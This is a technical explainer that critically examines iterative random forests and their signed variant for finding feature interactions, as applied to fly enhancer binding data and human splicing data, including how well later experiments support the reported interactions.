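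Basu and colleagues found similar results using between 10 and 30 outer samples, but individual scores are still imprecise. If a set is found in 21 of 30 samples, the 95% confidence interval for the score that unlimited resampling would give is 0.52 to 0.83. If it is found in 7 of 10, the interval is 0.40 to 0.89. A difference between 0.7 and 0.8 therefore means little. By default, the *iRF* package draws only one bootstrap sample, so every score is either 0 or 1.

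The score also stops distinguishing between sets once they are common enough. A set on 40% of paths and a set on 90% will both score close to 1, provided that RIT returns them without extra features. A score of 1 means that a set clears the cut-off in every sample, but does not show how strongly the set affects the outcome.

Basu and colleagues highlight interactions that score above 0.5, but no calculation shows that this is the score at which an interaction becomes believable. Other researchers have adopted the same threshold. For instance, *Specific histone modifications associate with alternative exon selection during mammalian development* ran iRF with 30 bootstraps and treated every interaction above 0.5 as meaningful. Stability selection, an older method that Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010 for single features, has a firmer theoretical basis. It fits a regression to many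 random subsamples and keeps the features that it selects most often. Under certain assumptions, this limits the expected number of falsely selected features, as the review *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) notes. Basu and colleagues derive no such limit for their score, although Behr, Wang and colleagues later proved results about when methods of this type recover interactions, in *Provable Boolean interaction recovery from tree ensemble obtained via random forests* (2022).

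### Errors that are perfectly stable

*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) measured the stability of popular interpretation methods across a range of benchmark datasets. The interpretations were often unstable, and notably less stable than the models' predictions. More accurate models did not have more stable interpretations.

A stable result can still be wrong. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* gives the example of a linear model that fits the data badly. The model may select the same features in every subsample, but they will not be the features that matter, because it is wrong in the same way each time. Two methods can also produce different discoveries that are both stable. The review concludes that stability is necessary but not sufficient.

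The bootstrap samples in iRF are all drawn from the same measurements. If an antibody in a ChIP assay also binds a second protein, the resulting error is present in all 30 samples, so it does not lower any stability score. The samples are also analyzed with the same method, including weights calculated on the full data and trees that split on one feature at a time. Under the stability principle, results should also be tested by changing the method. iRF varies the randomness inside the forest but does not try a different kind of model.

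Correlation between features can lower the score of a real interaction. Suppose {A, B} lies on 40% of paths, which makes recovery practically certain. If the data also contain a near copy of A, and each path uses one or the other at random, then {A, B} and {A copy, B} each lie on 20% of paths. The chance of recovering {A, B} in a given sample falls to 58%, even though the biology has not changed. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* describes the same weakness in stability selection, where correlated features can share the selections so that none of them appears stable.

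The most important limit is that features can share a path without interacting, as the earlier example of two additive factors showed. Suppose that four features each lie on 70% of paths, independently. All four then lie together on 24% of paths, so RIT returns a set containing them in more than 90% of searches. Such a set can earn a high stability score even if the effects of its members are additive.

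In practice, a difference between the two branches of a tree is not reliable evidence of an interaction. If A and B had purely additive effects, a tree that splits on A should in theory then split on B in both branches, with the same effect in each. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, a letter on the random forest literature, explains that random variation in a finite sample makes this extremely rare, except perhaps in very large samples. Drawing random candidates at each split makes the branches differ even more.

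*Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?* reports that real interactions in a forest are hard to distinguish from the features' separate effects and random variation. According to *Diversity Forests*, most methods that look for interactions in tree ensembles use splits on single features, and typically do poorly at distinguishing interacting pairs from pairs of features with strong separate effects. Basu and colleagues present their feature sets as candidate interactions and suggest choosing among them with tests of non-additivity. The signed version of iRF added filters for this purpose.

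### Scores based on prediction

A set can recur on decision paths without contributing much to accuracy. Basu and colleagues therefore proposed two more scores that measure how well the forest predicts when it can use only one set *S*.

Conditional prediction scores *S* by keeping the predictions of leaves whose paths contain all of *S* and replacing every other leaf's prediction with the overall share of positive observations, an uninformed guess. Suppose 10% of segments are active and a segment's path contains all of *S* in 200 of 500 trees. If those 200 trees predict "active", the segment's average prediction is (200 × 1 + 300 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.46. If they predict "inactive", it is 0.06. A segment whose paths never contain all of *S* gets 0.1. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve for these averages.

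Breiman's permutation importance shuffles a single feature's values among the observations, which breaks the feature's link to the outcome, and records how much accuracy the unchanged forest loses. Applying this directly to an interaction *S* would mean shuffling all its members, but a member may belong to several interactions, and shuffling it would disrupt all of them. Basu and colleagues instead shuffle every feature outside *S* and measure how accurate the forest remains.

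The scores favour sets of different sizes. Take the pair {A, B} and the triple {A, B, C}:

| Score | What it measures | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | How often the set returns when the data change | Smaller sets | The triple survives RIT's intersections no more often than the pair |
| Conditional prediction | Accuracy of the leaves whose paths contain the set | Smaller sets | Every path with the triple also contains the pair, so the pair keeps more leaves |
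| Permutation importance | Accuracy with all other features shuffled | Larger sets | The triple leaves one more feature intact |

At the extreme, a set of all the features would leave nothing to shuffle and would have the full accuracy of the forest. Comparing a pair with a set of six on any of these scores is therefore misleading, and Basu and colleagues had not yet found a way to put sets of different sizes on a common scale. On the fly and human data, the three rankings were qualitatively similar. That agreement supports the claim that the forest depends on the sets, but none of the scores compares a joint effect with the effect expected if the features acted additively. Two features with strong, purely additive effects could score highly on all three.

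### Running time and the limit on order

Basu and colleagues compared the speed of iRF and Rulefit3, a program by Friedman and Popescu that also extracts interactions from tree ensembles. Rulefit3 uses the H-statistic, which measures how far a model's joint response to several features departs from the sum of its responses to each one separately. The program first looks for features that appear to interact at all, then tests combinations of them.

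The comparison used balanced training and test sets of 731 fly segments each and random subsets of 10 to 80 features, with results averaged over ten repetitions. iRF ran for three rounds with ten bootstrap samples. iRF and Rulefit3 predicted about equally well. iRF's running time grew in proportion to the number of features, while Rulefit3's grew far more steeply, even though it considered sets of at most three features. The number of possible triples rises from 120 with 10 features to 82,160 with 80.

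The comparison shows how well the search scales, but Rulefit3 spent its time testing for departures from additivity in its model, which iRF does not do. iRF still needs substantial computing resources. On the human data, with 11,911 training observations and 270 features, three rounds and 30 bootstrap samples took 27 minutes on 24 processor cores, and the profiler recorded about 500 gigabytes of memory use.

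RIT sets no maximum interaction order, but the depth of the trees limits the order it can find. Paths have about 12 splits for the fly training data and 14 for the human data, by the earlier estimate of log₂ *n*. Doubling the number of observations adds only about one split.

The practical limit is usually lower because few segments contain a large combination. If six independent proteins each bind strongly to half of the segments, all six bind strongly to one segment in 64, or about 61 of the 3,912 fly training segments. For ten proteins, the expected number is about four. Deep trees can isolate four segments, but a bootstrap sample will often contain only two or three of them.

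## What the first version found in fly enhancers and human splicing

Basu and colleagues applied iRF to existing data on enhancers in fly embryos and on RNA splicing in a human leukaemia cell line. They checked the pairs they found in the fly data against earlier research, without running new laboratory tests, and offered the larger combinations as candidates for other groups to test.

### Predicting which DNA segments are active

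The fly data cover 7,809 DNA segments, each 100 to 3,000 letters long. Other researchers had tested these segments in living embryos by joining each one to a reporter gene, inserting both at a fixed place in the fly genome and staining the embryos to see where the reporter was switched on. Basu and colleagues labelled a segment active if it produced a pattern of expression at the blastoderm stage, early in development. About 10% of the segments were active.

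The features came from ChIP assays of 23 transcription factors and 13 histone marks. For each assay, the feature was the strongest binding signal in the segment. Some proteins had more than one assay, which brought the total to 80 features.

Basu and colleagues trained the forest on 3,912 segments and tested it on the other 3,897. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.5, where random guessing would give about 0.1. At the cut-off they chose on the training data, 71% of the segments that the forest classified as active were active. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predicted and true labels and is 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.43. With 10% of segments active, the 71% and 0.43 figures imply that the forest found only about 30% of the active ones. The results could easily omit combinations that govern the rest.

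The segments are also not a random sample of the genome, because researchers had chosen them using earlier knowledge. Berman and colleagues, who produced some of the data, had looked for enhancers where binding sites for patterning factors cluster. A rule that holds among such segments may not hold elsewhere in the genome.

The weighted rounds clearly changed what iRF found here, even though accuracy was the same in every round. An ordinary forest gave no sets of three with a stability score above 0.5, while the fifth round gave nine.

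### The twenty pairs

Twenty pairs of transcription factors scored above 0.5, involving only eight of the 23 factors. Giant, Krüppel, Hunchback and Bicoid divide the embryo from head to tail, with Bicoid concentrated at the head end. Twist acts on the belly side. Zelda helps switch on the embryo's own genes, which take over from the RNA the mother supplied. The other two are Medea and Dichaete. The table groups the pairs by the kind of earlier research Basu and colleagues cite for them.

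| Earlier research cited | Pairs, with stability scores |
|---|---|
| Studies of Zelda | Giant–Zelda 1.0, Twist–Zelda 1.0, Krüppel–Zelda 0.97, Medea–Zelda 0.83, Hunchback–Zelda 0.80, Bicoid–Zelda 0.63 |
| A genome-wide survey of binding | Giant–Twist 1.0, Krüppel–Twist 1.0, Bicoid–Twist 0.93 |
| Other studies | Giant–Hunchback 1.0, Giant–Krüppel 1.0, Bicoid–Giant 0.93, Hunchback–Twist 0.93, Medea–Twist 0.93, Hunchback–Krüppel 0.80, Bicoid–Krüppel 0.67 |
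| None found | Giant–Medea 0.97, Krüppel–Medea 0.90, Dichaete–Giant 0.87, Dichaete–Twist 0.73 |

The pairs that iRF returned involve eight factors, which could form 28 pairs. Of these, 22 include Giant, Twist, Zelda or Krüppel. iRF returned 20 of those 22 and none of the six pairs among the other four factors. Strong separate effects could produce this pattern without any interaction, because heavily weighted features appear on many decision paths, alongside almost any other useful feature.

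The scores in the table come from the preprint's supplement, and some differ from those in the main text. The main text gives 0.93 for Giant–Hunchback and 0.73 for Hunchback–Krüppel, as does the journal version. The journal's chart of the most stable interactions places Hunchback–Twist and Krüppel–Medea at about 0.7, while the supplement gives 0.93 and 0.90. Two runs with different random draws would explain such differences, though neither version of the paper includes this explanation. All of these pairs score above 0.5 in both sets, but their order is not reliable.

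### How much the earlier research confirms

According to the abstract, 16 of the 20 pairs (80%) were already known as physical interactions. The supplement uses a looser test, counting a pair if one factor regulates the expression of the other, or if earlier research linked joint binding by the two to higher expression of other genes. Neither condition requires the proteins to touch, and Basu and colleagues note that their interactions need not be physical complexes.

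The first condition also tests something different from what iRF detects. Giant and Krüppel meet it because Giant represses the *Krüppel* gene. But iRF found that binding by the two proteins together helps predict whether a DNA segment is active, and one protein could regulate the other's gene even if this were false.

An 80% success rate means little without knowing how often randomly chosen pairs would pass. That rate is probably high, because these proteins are among the most closely studied in developmental biology. *In-silico identification and comparison of transcription factor binding sites cluster*, summarizing earlier research, reports that *Krüppel* has binding sites for Hunchback, Bicoid and Giant, and that Hunchback and Bicoid both regulate *giant*. This covers five of the six pairs among Bicoid, Giant, Hunchback and Krüppel. For the sixth, Bicoid–Hunchback, *Dissecting the sharp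 response of a canonical developmental enhancer* reports that a *hunchback* enhancer needs intact Bicoid sites to drive strong expression. All six pairs therefore pass, so any method that picked pairs from this group would have a 100% success rate. iRF returned all of them except Bicoid–Hunchback.

Basu and colleagues do not report how many of the eight pairs that iRF left out would pass. At least one does, so at least 17 of the 28 pairs (61%) pass. If exactly 17 pass, a random choice of 20 pairs would include 16 or more passing ones only about 0.2% of the time, and iRF did much better than chance. But if four of the eight pass, the total is 20 of 28 (71%), and a random choice would do as well 13% of the time. These probabilities are rough because they treat pairs that share a factor as independent evidence.

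The result also depends on how strictly one reads the second condition. *Dissecting the sharp response of a canonical developmental enhancer* lists 11 factors that regulate the gene *even-skipped*, including six of the eight factors in the table. A lenient reader could count any two of those six as acting together on that gene. Dichaete–Giant would then pass, raising iRF's score to 17 of 20, or 85%. But five of the eight omitted pairs would also pass, so the base rate would be 22 of 28, or 79%.

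Some pairs also have less specific support than their citations suggest. Six of the 16 pairs involve Zelda, and one study by Harrison and colleagues is cited for all six. It found that Zelda binding marks the regions that become active when the embryo's own genes switch on. That finding would probably support pairing Zelda with most factors that pattern the embryo at this stage. Another three pairs rest on a survey of where factors bind in the blastoderm, which is the same kind of data that iRF analysed.

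Basu and colleagues write that the results for pairs make them hopeful that follow-up work will confirm the larger sets. That inference is only as strong as the advantage over the base rate, which nobody has measured. *DeepROCK* (2023) and *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024) nevertheless used the list as "ground truth" when they reanalysed the same data. The list contains only pairs that iRF had returned, so it leaves out Bicoid–Hunchback.

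### Zelda, Giant and Krüppel

The most stable triple was Zelda, Giant and Twist, with a score of 1.0. Basu and colleagues looked more closely at Zelda, Giant and Krüppel, which scored 0.7. They plotted the share of held-out segments that were active at each level of Zelda and Giant binding, separately for segments with Krüppel binding below and above its median. Fewer than 10% of the segments below the median were active, whatever the levels of Zelda and Giant binding, but the share rose to as much as 60% for segments above the median that Zelda and Giant also bound strongly.

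Basu and colleagues interpreted this as an AND rule that holds for some of the enhancers. *Signed iterative random forests to identify enhancer-associated transcription factor binding* (2018) later reported, using the signed version of the method, that segments with all three factors bound were nearly three times as likely to be active as segments with any two.

Because the plots use held-out segments, they are evidence about the data and not only about the forest. They also suggest that the factors' joint effect is well above the sum of their separate effects. They are weaker evidence that the combination needs all three factors. Suppose that 5% of segments are active when at most one factor binds strongly, 20% when two do and 60% when all three do. Each pair then adds 15 points that its members do not add separately, so the three pairs would bring the share for all three factors to 5 +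 45 = 50%. Only the remaining 10 points would require a three-way interaction, although the plot would look like an AND rule.

Another difficulty is that Giant and Krüppel are repressors at the best-studied enhancer of this kind, the stripe 2 enhancer of *even-skipped*, which switches the gene on in a band two or three cells wide. According to *Transcriptional enhancers and their communication with gene promoters*, Bicoid and Hunchback activate the enhancer in the front part of the embryo, while Giant and Krüppel switch it off on either side of the band.

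This can produce an apparent AND rule even though neither repressor activates anything. The binding data come from whole embryos, so they combine the signal from all cells. A segment like the stripe 2 enhancer can show strong Giant binding from the cells in front of the band and strong Krüppel binding from the cells behind it, and also count as active because it drives expression in the band. The forest would then correctly learn that active segments tend to have both proteins bound, but the binding and the activity would occur in different cells.

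The three proteins may also simply bind wherever DNA is accessible. Basu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the proteins bind overlapping sets of regions.

### Later experiments on the fly candidates

If Giant is needed for activation, removing its binding sites from the stripe 2 enhancer should reduce expression. *Unified bursting strategies in ectopic and endogenous even-skipped expression patterns* describes a direct test, in which researchers disrupted three Giant sites in the complete enhancer and filmed transcription in living embryos. Between stripes 1 and 2, where Giant normally represses expression, transcription lasted for 30 to 35 minutes instead of fading after about 20 minutes of the relevant stage.

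The effect of losing Giant's sites depends on the surrounding DNA. Earlier experiments had used only the minimal enhancer, a core of 484 letters, and removing Giant's sites from it made the stripe spread much further towards the head. *A Mutation in the Drosophila melanogaster eve Stripe 2 Minimal Enhancer* compares the deletion of one Giant site in this core and in a longer version, and concludes that the flanking sequences buffer the loss. *Hunchback is counter-repressed to regulate even-skipped stripe 2 expression in Drosophila embryos* describes Krüppel as the repressor thought to set the stripe's rear border.

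There is better evidence for Basu and colleagues' interpretation of Zelda. They found that segments with Zelda bound alone were rarely active, and suggested that it makes other factors more effective. In *Temporal control of gene expression by the pioneer factor Zelda*, researchers added Zelda sites to an enhancer of the gene *snail* and measured how long half of the cells in the gene's normal territory took to switch on. The time fell from about 18 minutes to 13 with one extra site and 9.5 with two. This supports the idea that Zelda speeds up activation, but the experiment altered only Zelda's sites, so it did not test a combination of factors.

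Bicoid–Zelda, the pair with the lowest score in the table, has been tested more directly. *Quantitative dissection of transcription in development yields evidence for transcription-factor-driven chromatin accessibility* reports measurements of transcription from the Bicoid-driven *hunchback* promoter in embryos with and without the Zelda protein that the mother normally supplies. It concludes that transcription factors themselves help to make the DNA accessible. The pair was not a new prediction, however, since Basu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Bicoid-driven transcription depends on Zelda.

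The interactions among Zelda, Giant and Krüppel and among Zelda, Giant and Twist remain candidates. No published experiment appears to have altered all three factors in either triple together and measured whether the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects.

### Splicing in human leukaemia cells

In splicing, a cell cuts some stretches out of the RNA copy of a gene and joins the rest, called exons, into the finished message. Many exons are optional, so one gene can produce several messages. Basu and colleagues used data on 23,823 exons from K562, a human leukaemia cell line. They labelled an exon as included if more than 70% of messages contained it and as excluded if fewer than 30% did. They left out the exons in between, whose inclusion varies most.

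The 270 features came from ChIP assays of 107 transcription factors and 11 histone marks, and each was again the strongest signal over the exon. Two rounds of weighting gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.51 on 11,912 held-out exons, 7% better than an ordinary forest. About 90% of the exons were included, so Basu and colleagues measured accuracy on the rarer excluded ones, for which guessing would score about 0.1. However, the combination they emphasise is associated with inclusion.

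That combination has six members. Two measure RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. One measures the polymerase in general, and the other measures polymerase with a phosphate group at a position called serine 2, which is typical when the enzyme is partway through a gene. The other four are the histone marks H3K36me3, H3K79me2, H3K9me1 and H4K20me1. Each name gives the histone, the position on it and the number of methyl groups, so H3K36me3 is three methyl groups on position 36 of histone H3.

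The full set of six had a stability score of 0.5, and two of its five-member subsets scored 1.0. With 30 bootstrap samples, the 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.5 runs from 0.33 to 0.67. The two subsets leave out different members, so each of the six belongs to at least one set that iRF returned in all the samples, but the evidence that all six belong together is weaker.

The set may also reflect a single process, transcription. All 20 combinations in the paper's chart of stable splicing interactions include H3K36me3 and consist only of histone marks and polymerase, although most of the features measured other proteins. Polymerase and several of these marks accumulate along genes that the cell is transcribing, so an exon with high values for all six could simply lie in a heavily transcribed gene. Basu and colleagues kept only exons with many RNA reads, which excludes silent genes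 but leaves differences in transcription among active ones.

Basu and colleagues suggest that the marks may sit together on the same nucleosome, the spool of histones that DNA winds around, and that H3K36me3 and H4K20me1 interact directly. ChIP data from millions of cells cannot show this, since the two marks could be in different cells. Basu and colleagues also state that earlier work found these marks essential for splicing patterns in the early embryo. The reference they give, a 1998 report by Hallmann and colleagues on the needle biopsy of a thymus tumour, cannot support this claim and is presumably a citation error.

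### Later evidence on the histone marks

Another group has since run iRF on splicing in seven tissues of mouse embryos. *Specific histone modifications associate with alternative exon selection during mammalian development* reports that the strongest interaction was between H3K36me3 and H3K4me1. The same two marks occur together in three of the 20 combinations from K562. H3K36me3 was also the best single predictor in every tissue, even among genes with similar levels of expression, so transcription level alone is unlikely to explain its role. The mouse data could not reproduce the set of six because they did not include polymerase or the other three marks in that set. The study did not test the interactions in the laboratory.

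The review *Histone Marks-Dependent Effect on Alternative Splicing* lists the mouse study's H3K4me1 result, a statistical association, alongside mechanisms that laboratories have worked out in cells. Someone checking an iRF result against the literature could therefore count that association as independent confirmation.

Laboratory evidence is strongest for H3K36me3 on its own. The enzyme SETD2 produces this mark, and losing SETD2 causes widespread RNA processing errors that affect nearly a quarter of expressed genes, according to the review *Emerging role of SETD2 in the development and function of immune cells*. In one known mechanism, the protein MRG15 binds to the mark and brings a splicing regulator to the exon. In *Elevated levels of the methyltransferase SETD2 causes transcription and alternative splicing changes*, researchers put a shortened form of SETD2 into cells that lacked the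 enzyme and found 1,945 altered splicing events.

Splicing also affects the mark. *SETD2*, another review, describes experiments in which depleting a splicing factor lowered H3K36me3, and others in which removing splice sites shifted it along the gene. An association between H3K36me3 and exon inclusion could therefore arise because the mark affects splicing or because splicing affects the mark, and iRF cannot distinguish the two. Removing SETD2 does not show whether the mark at a particular exon affects its splicing either, because it changes the mark across the whole genome and may alter splicing indirectly through other genes.

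The evidence for H3K79me2, another member of the set, is an association. *Integrative analysis reveals functional and regulatory roles of H3K79me2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared splicing with the mark in 34 normal and cancerous cell types and found more of the mark at skipped exons and at one type of alternative splice site.

Basu and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which is to change marks at chosen places with CRISPR-based tools and see whether their effects on splicing are additive. Nobody appears to have done this for the combination they found. Testing every on-off combination of six features would take 64 conditions. Two of the six are forms of the polymerase, and removing them would also stop the transcription that splicing depends on.

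## Adding direction and filtering out false interactions

The first version of iRF returns a set such as {A, B} without showing whether activity goes with high or low values of A and B. It also returns sets whose members share decision paths without interacting. Kumbier and colleagues addressed both problems with signed iterative random forests (siRF), which records the direction of every split and discards sets that a simpler explanation could account for. They first posted the work in October 2018 and later retitled it *Signed iterative random forests to identify enhancer-associated transcription factor binding*.

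### What a knockdown would show

Two transcription factors could control enhancers through an AND rule or an OR rule. Kumbier and colleagues also describe a case that they call XOR, in which some enhancers are active when both factors bind strongly and others when both bind weakly. (This is the mirror image of the XOR rule in the earlier simulations.)

iRF returns {A, B} in all three cases, but a knockdown experiment would come out differently in each. The table takes an enhancer to which both factors bind strongly at the start, and assumes that binding causes the activity.

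| Rule | Lower A only | Lower B only | Lower both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Off | Off | Off |
| OR | On | On | Off |
| XOR | Off | Off | On |

A researcher who lowered only A under an OR rule would see no change and might conclude that A has no effect. The number of possible experiments grows quickly with more factors, so it helps to know in advance which combinations are associated with activity.

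### Signed features

A split on feature A sends observations below a threshold down one branch, which siRF labels A−, and the rest down the other, which it labels A+. The signed interaction of a leaf is the set of these labels on its path. siRF drops the thresholds because they vary from tree to tree. If one tree splits Zelda binding at 1.8 and another at 2.1, siRF labels the branch above the threshold Zelda+ in both.

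In the toy tree, the unsigned set {A, B} lay on the path of every active segment and a third of the inactive ones. The signed set {A+, B+} lies on every active path and no inactive path, because the 100 inactive segments with strong A and weak B have {A+, B−} on their paths. siRF runs the same search with random intersection trees. Adding signs doubles the number of possible labels but not the number on each path, so the search takes about as long as before.

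When a deep tree splits on the same feature twice along one path, siRF keeps only the direction of the first split. *The R package iRF* describes the software as doing the same. Kumbier and colleagues found that these simplified rules predicted about as well as the full rules. However, the simplified rules cannot represent an enhancer that responds only to a middle level of a protein, because that requires both a lower and an upper threshold.

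### Prevalence and precision

siRF scores each signed set *S* by two quantities. One is its prevalence in class *C*, written prev_C(*S*), which siRF calculates within each tree and averages over the forest. Unlike the stability score, prevalence still separates moderately common sets from very common ones, and it does not depend on the settings of the random search.

The other is precision, written prec(*S*), the share of observations on paths containing *S* that are actually active, again averaged over trees. Kumbier and colleagues calculated it on held-out data, because a deep tree fits its own training data almost perfectly.

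A set can have high precision but low prevalence. In the fly results, Bicoid and Giant had the highest precision of any pair, at 0.66, but appeared on only 1.6% of the paths to activity. Giant and Zelda had a precision of 0.60 and a prevalence of 22%.

### Three comparisons with a simple baseline

Kumbier and colleagues then test whether a simpler explanation could produce the same numbers. Each of their three scores subtracts a baseline, and a score of zero or less means the baseline is an adequate explanation.

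| Score | Formula for active segments | What a positive score is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Class difference | prev₁(*S*) − prev₀(*S*) | The set is more common on paths to activity than on paths to inactivity |
| Dependence score | Largest value of prev₁(*S*) − prev₁(*S*′) × prev₁(*S*″), where *S*′ is one member and *S*″ the rest | The members appear together more often than if the trees had selected them independently |
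| Precision gain | prec(*S*) minus the highest precision of any subset with one member fewer | Every member improves the prediction |

The class difference restores the comparison between classes that was missing from the first version's pseudocode. The precision gain filters out false interactions that the order of a tree's splits can create. Suppose a segment is active when either A or B is strong. A tree that splits on A first sends all the strong-A segments to an active leaf, then splits the weak-A segments on B. The second active leaf has the path {A−, B+}, which wrongly suggests that weak A contributes to activity. In noise-free data, {B+} alone is just as precise, so the gain is zero and the pair is removed.

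The filtering algorithm applies the scores across bootstrap samples:

1. Draw *B* bootstrap samples and grow a forest on each, using the final weights from the earlier rounds.
2. Run the random search on each forest and pool every signed set that any run returns.
3. Calculate the three scores for every pooled set in every forest.
4. Discard a set if any one of its scores is zero or less in more than a share τ of the forests.

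Kumbier and colleagues set τ to 0.5, so with 50 samples they keep a set if each of its scores is positive in at least 25 forests. They chose this level because it improved the results of their simulations without being too strict. It does not limit the expected number of false interactions. A set enters the pool if it turns up in at least one of the 50 searches, so the old requirement of a stability score above 0.5 no longer applies.

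### Testing the dependence score

For sets of three or more features, the printed formula can pass a set that includes an unrelated feature. Suppose A, B and C each appear on half of the paths to activity, and A and B appear together on 40% of them, well above the 25% expected if the trees selected them independently. C is unrelated to both, so all three appear together on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the paths. Separating C from {A, B} gives 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0, which is correct because C plays no part. Separating A from {B, C} gives 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.075, as does separating B from {A, C}. The formula takes the largest value, so the triple scores 0.075 and passes. If it took the smallest, the triple would score 0 and fail.

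The precision gain filters out this error only some of the time. If C is irrelevant, {A+, B+, C+} should be no more precise than {A+, B+}. In data without noise the gain is exactly zero and the triple is removed, but in noisy data the gain falls slightly above or below zero by chance, and roughly half of such triples would pass. More bootstrap samples do not help much if every forest is scored on the same held-out observations. If C raises activity by a fixed amount whatever A and B do, the precision gain is positive, and the strong link between A and B can still give the triple a high enough dependence score to pass. The output would then list a three-way interaction, although the data contain only an interaction between A and B and a separate effect of C.

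According to *The R package iRF*, the code has changed since the papers appeared, so the released software may behave differently. The software reports a precision gain for each set, which gives users the same partial safeguard. According to the manual, *iRF* by default returns signed interactions and calculates the scores on out-of-bag observations instead of a separate test set.

The dependence score does not measure departure from additivity, even for a pair, which can be split in only one way. This is easiest to see in an idealised forest that classifies every training observation correctly and splits on both A and B along every path. The prevalence of {A+, B+} is then the share of active observations in which both features are high. The table gives the score for rates of activity from the earlier examples and for a perfect AND rule. In the first four rows, each feature is high in half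 of the observations, independently of the other.

| Activity with neither, A only, B only, both | prev₁ of the pair | Product of the separate prevalences | Dependence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 40%, 40%, 70% (additive) | 0.438 | 0.473 | −0.035 |
| 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% (multiplicative) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.11%, 0.95%, 0.67%, 4.50% (smoking and asbestos) | 0.722 | 0.726 | −0.004 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% (perfect AND rule) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
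| 10%, 40%, 40%, 70%, with A and B usually high together | 0.700 | 0.640 | +0.060 |

The score is zero when the effects multiply, so its baseline is the multiplicative expectation. It removes the additive pair, as Kumbier and colleagues intended, but it also removes smoking and asbestos, which interact strongly on the additive scale.

The perfect AND rule scores exactly zero, because both features are high in every active observation, which leaves no dependence between them to measure. The algorithm discards scores of zero, so in this idealised forest it would discard the clearest interaction. In real forests, some paths to activity skip A or B, which moves the score above or below zero. In simulations, siRF still recovered AND rules.

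The last row is the most worrying for genomic data. The effects are additive, but the features are correlated, with both high in 40% of observations, both low in 40%, and each high alone in 10%. This correlation alone makes the dependence score positive. The pair also has a class difference of 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 and a precision gain of 0.70 − 0.64 = 0.06, so it passes all three filters even though the features do not interact on the additive scale. The fly transcription factors bind overlapping sets of regions, so their binding is correlated in the same way.

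### Simulations with one and two rules

Kumbier and colleagues tested siRF on 1,000 observations of 50 independent features and on real binding measurements for 7,808 fly DNA segments. They chose the rule that made an observation active and repeated each simulation 100 times. They then ranked the recovered sets by class difference and calculated the area under the ranking's precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Any part of a true rule counted as correct, so a value near 1 does not mean that siRF found the complete rule. Ranking by any of the other scores gave worse results in every simulation.

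The simplest rule made an observation active with probability 0.8 if four features were all high. With independent features, the signed and unsigned versions both ranked the sets almost perfectly. With the correlated fly measurements, the unsigned version scored 0.8 and the signed version with filters scored 0.99. The unsigned search returned many large false sets because it merges paths that use the same features in different directions.

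In another simulation with two AND rules, an observation could be active if features 1 and 2 were high and features 3 and 4 were low, or the reverse. Only two of the 16 signed versions of the full set were correct, whereas the unsigned method had a single set of four to find. The signed method still ranked its sets better on both kinds of data.

The hardest test added together two AND rules, each of which used three different features and contributed 0.4 to the probability of activity. The unsigned version recovered many combinations of the six relevant features but did not separate the features of one rule from those of the other, and its score fell considerably. Adding signs improved the ranking substantially, and the filters improved it further.

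The dependence score works well here. In the idealised forest with independent features, it is about +0.05 for a pair from the same rule and about −0.05 for a pair from different rules. However, all three simulations give the method an advantage because their rules are made of thresholds, like the splits in a tree.

### The fly enhancers again

Kumbier and colleagues then returned to the fly enhancers. They kept the same division into training and held-out segments but used only the binding of 24 transcription factors as features. They ran 25 rounds of weighting, 50 bootstrap samples and 2,500 intersection trees per search. After filtering, 34 pairs and seven triples remained.

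Every label in the list is a plus, so the signs did not separate activators from repressors, and siRF found no set in which weak binding was associated with activity. Kumbier and colleagues interpret this to mean that a protein has to bind a segment somewhere in the embryo to be a plausible regulator of it.

Fifteen of the 20 pairs from the first version remained. The five that disappeared were Giant–Twist, Krüppel–Twist, Dichaete–Twist, Medea–Zelda and Bicoid–Krüppel. The filters removed Giant–Twist and Krüppel–Twist despite their perfect stability scores of 1.0.

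Kumbier and colleagues offer a reason for three of the five. Nobody had reported Dichaete–Twist before, and the other two each join a factor that patterns the embryo from head to tail with one that patterns it from back to belly. The researchers expected the filters to remove such pairs because the evidence for them is weaker. But the filters kept Hunchback–Twist and Bicoid–Twist, which also cross the two axes, and two new pairs that join Dorsal, another back-to-belly factor, with Krüppel and Hunchback.

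The filters did not favour pairs with support in earlier research either. They kept 12 of the 16 pairs that Basu and colleagues counted as known and three of the four without support, which is 75% of each group. The numbers are too small to show that the filters are uninformative, but there is no sign that filtering brought the list closer to known biology.

Fourteen of the 34 pairs lay on 2% or less of the paths to activity, including all three Bicoid pairs among the 15 surviving pairs. By the earlier calculation for random intersection trees, a pair at 2% has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of appearing even once in 50 searches of this size. Either the prevalence of these pairs varied widely between bootstrap samples or the software did not search as described, and in both cases the pairs are weak candidates.

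### Giant, Hunchback and Krüppel

One of the seven triples, Giant, Hunchback and Krüppel, had already been studied in the laboratory. All three proteins regulate the *even-skipped* stripe 2 enhancer, and Kumbier and colleagues call the triple one of the few three-way interactions in the fly embryo with experimental support. About 62% of held-out segments on paths with all three factors high were active, roughly six times the share in the whole dataset.

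The third factor adds less than this comparison suggests. Giant and Hunchback reach 58% precision without a condition on Krüppel, so adding Krüppel gains four points. Across the seven triples, the gain over the best pair is about four to seven points. Kumbier and colleagues found a larger, nearly threefold increase for Giant, Krüppel and Zelda because they compared segments with all three factors high against segments with two high and the third low. Most segments that bind two of these proteins strongly probably bind the third as well, so the pair and the triple have similar precision.

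The list contains a known triple, Giant, Hunchback and Krüppel, but this could be chance. The seven triples draw on only six factors, which can form 20 triples, so a random choice of seven from those 20 would include the known one 35% of the time.

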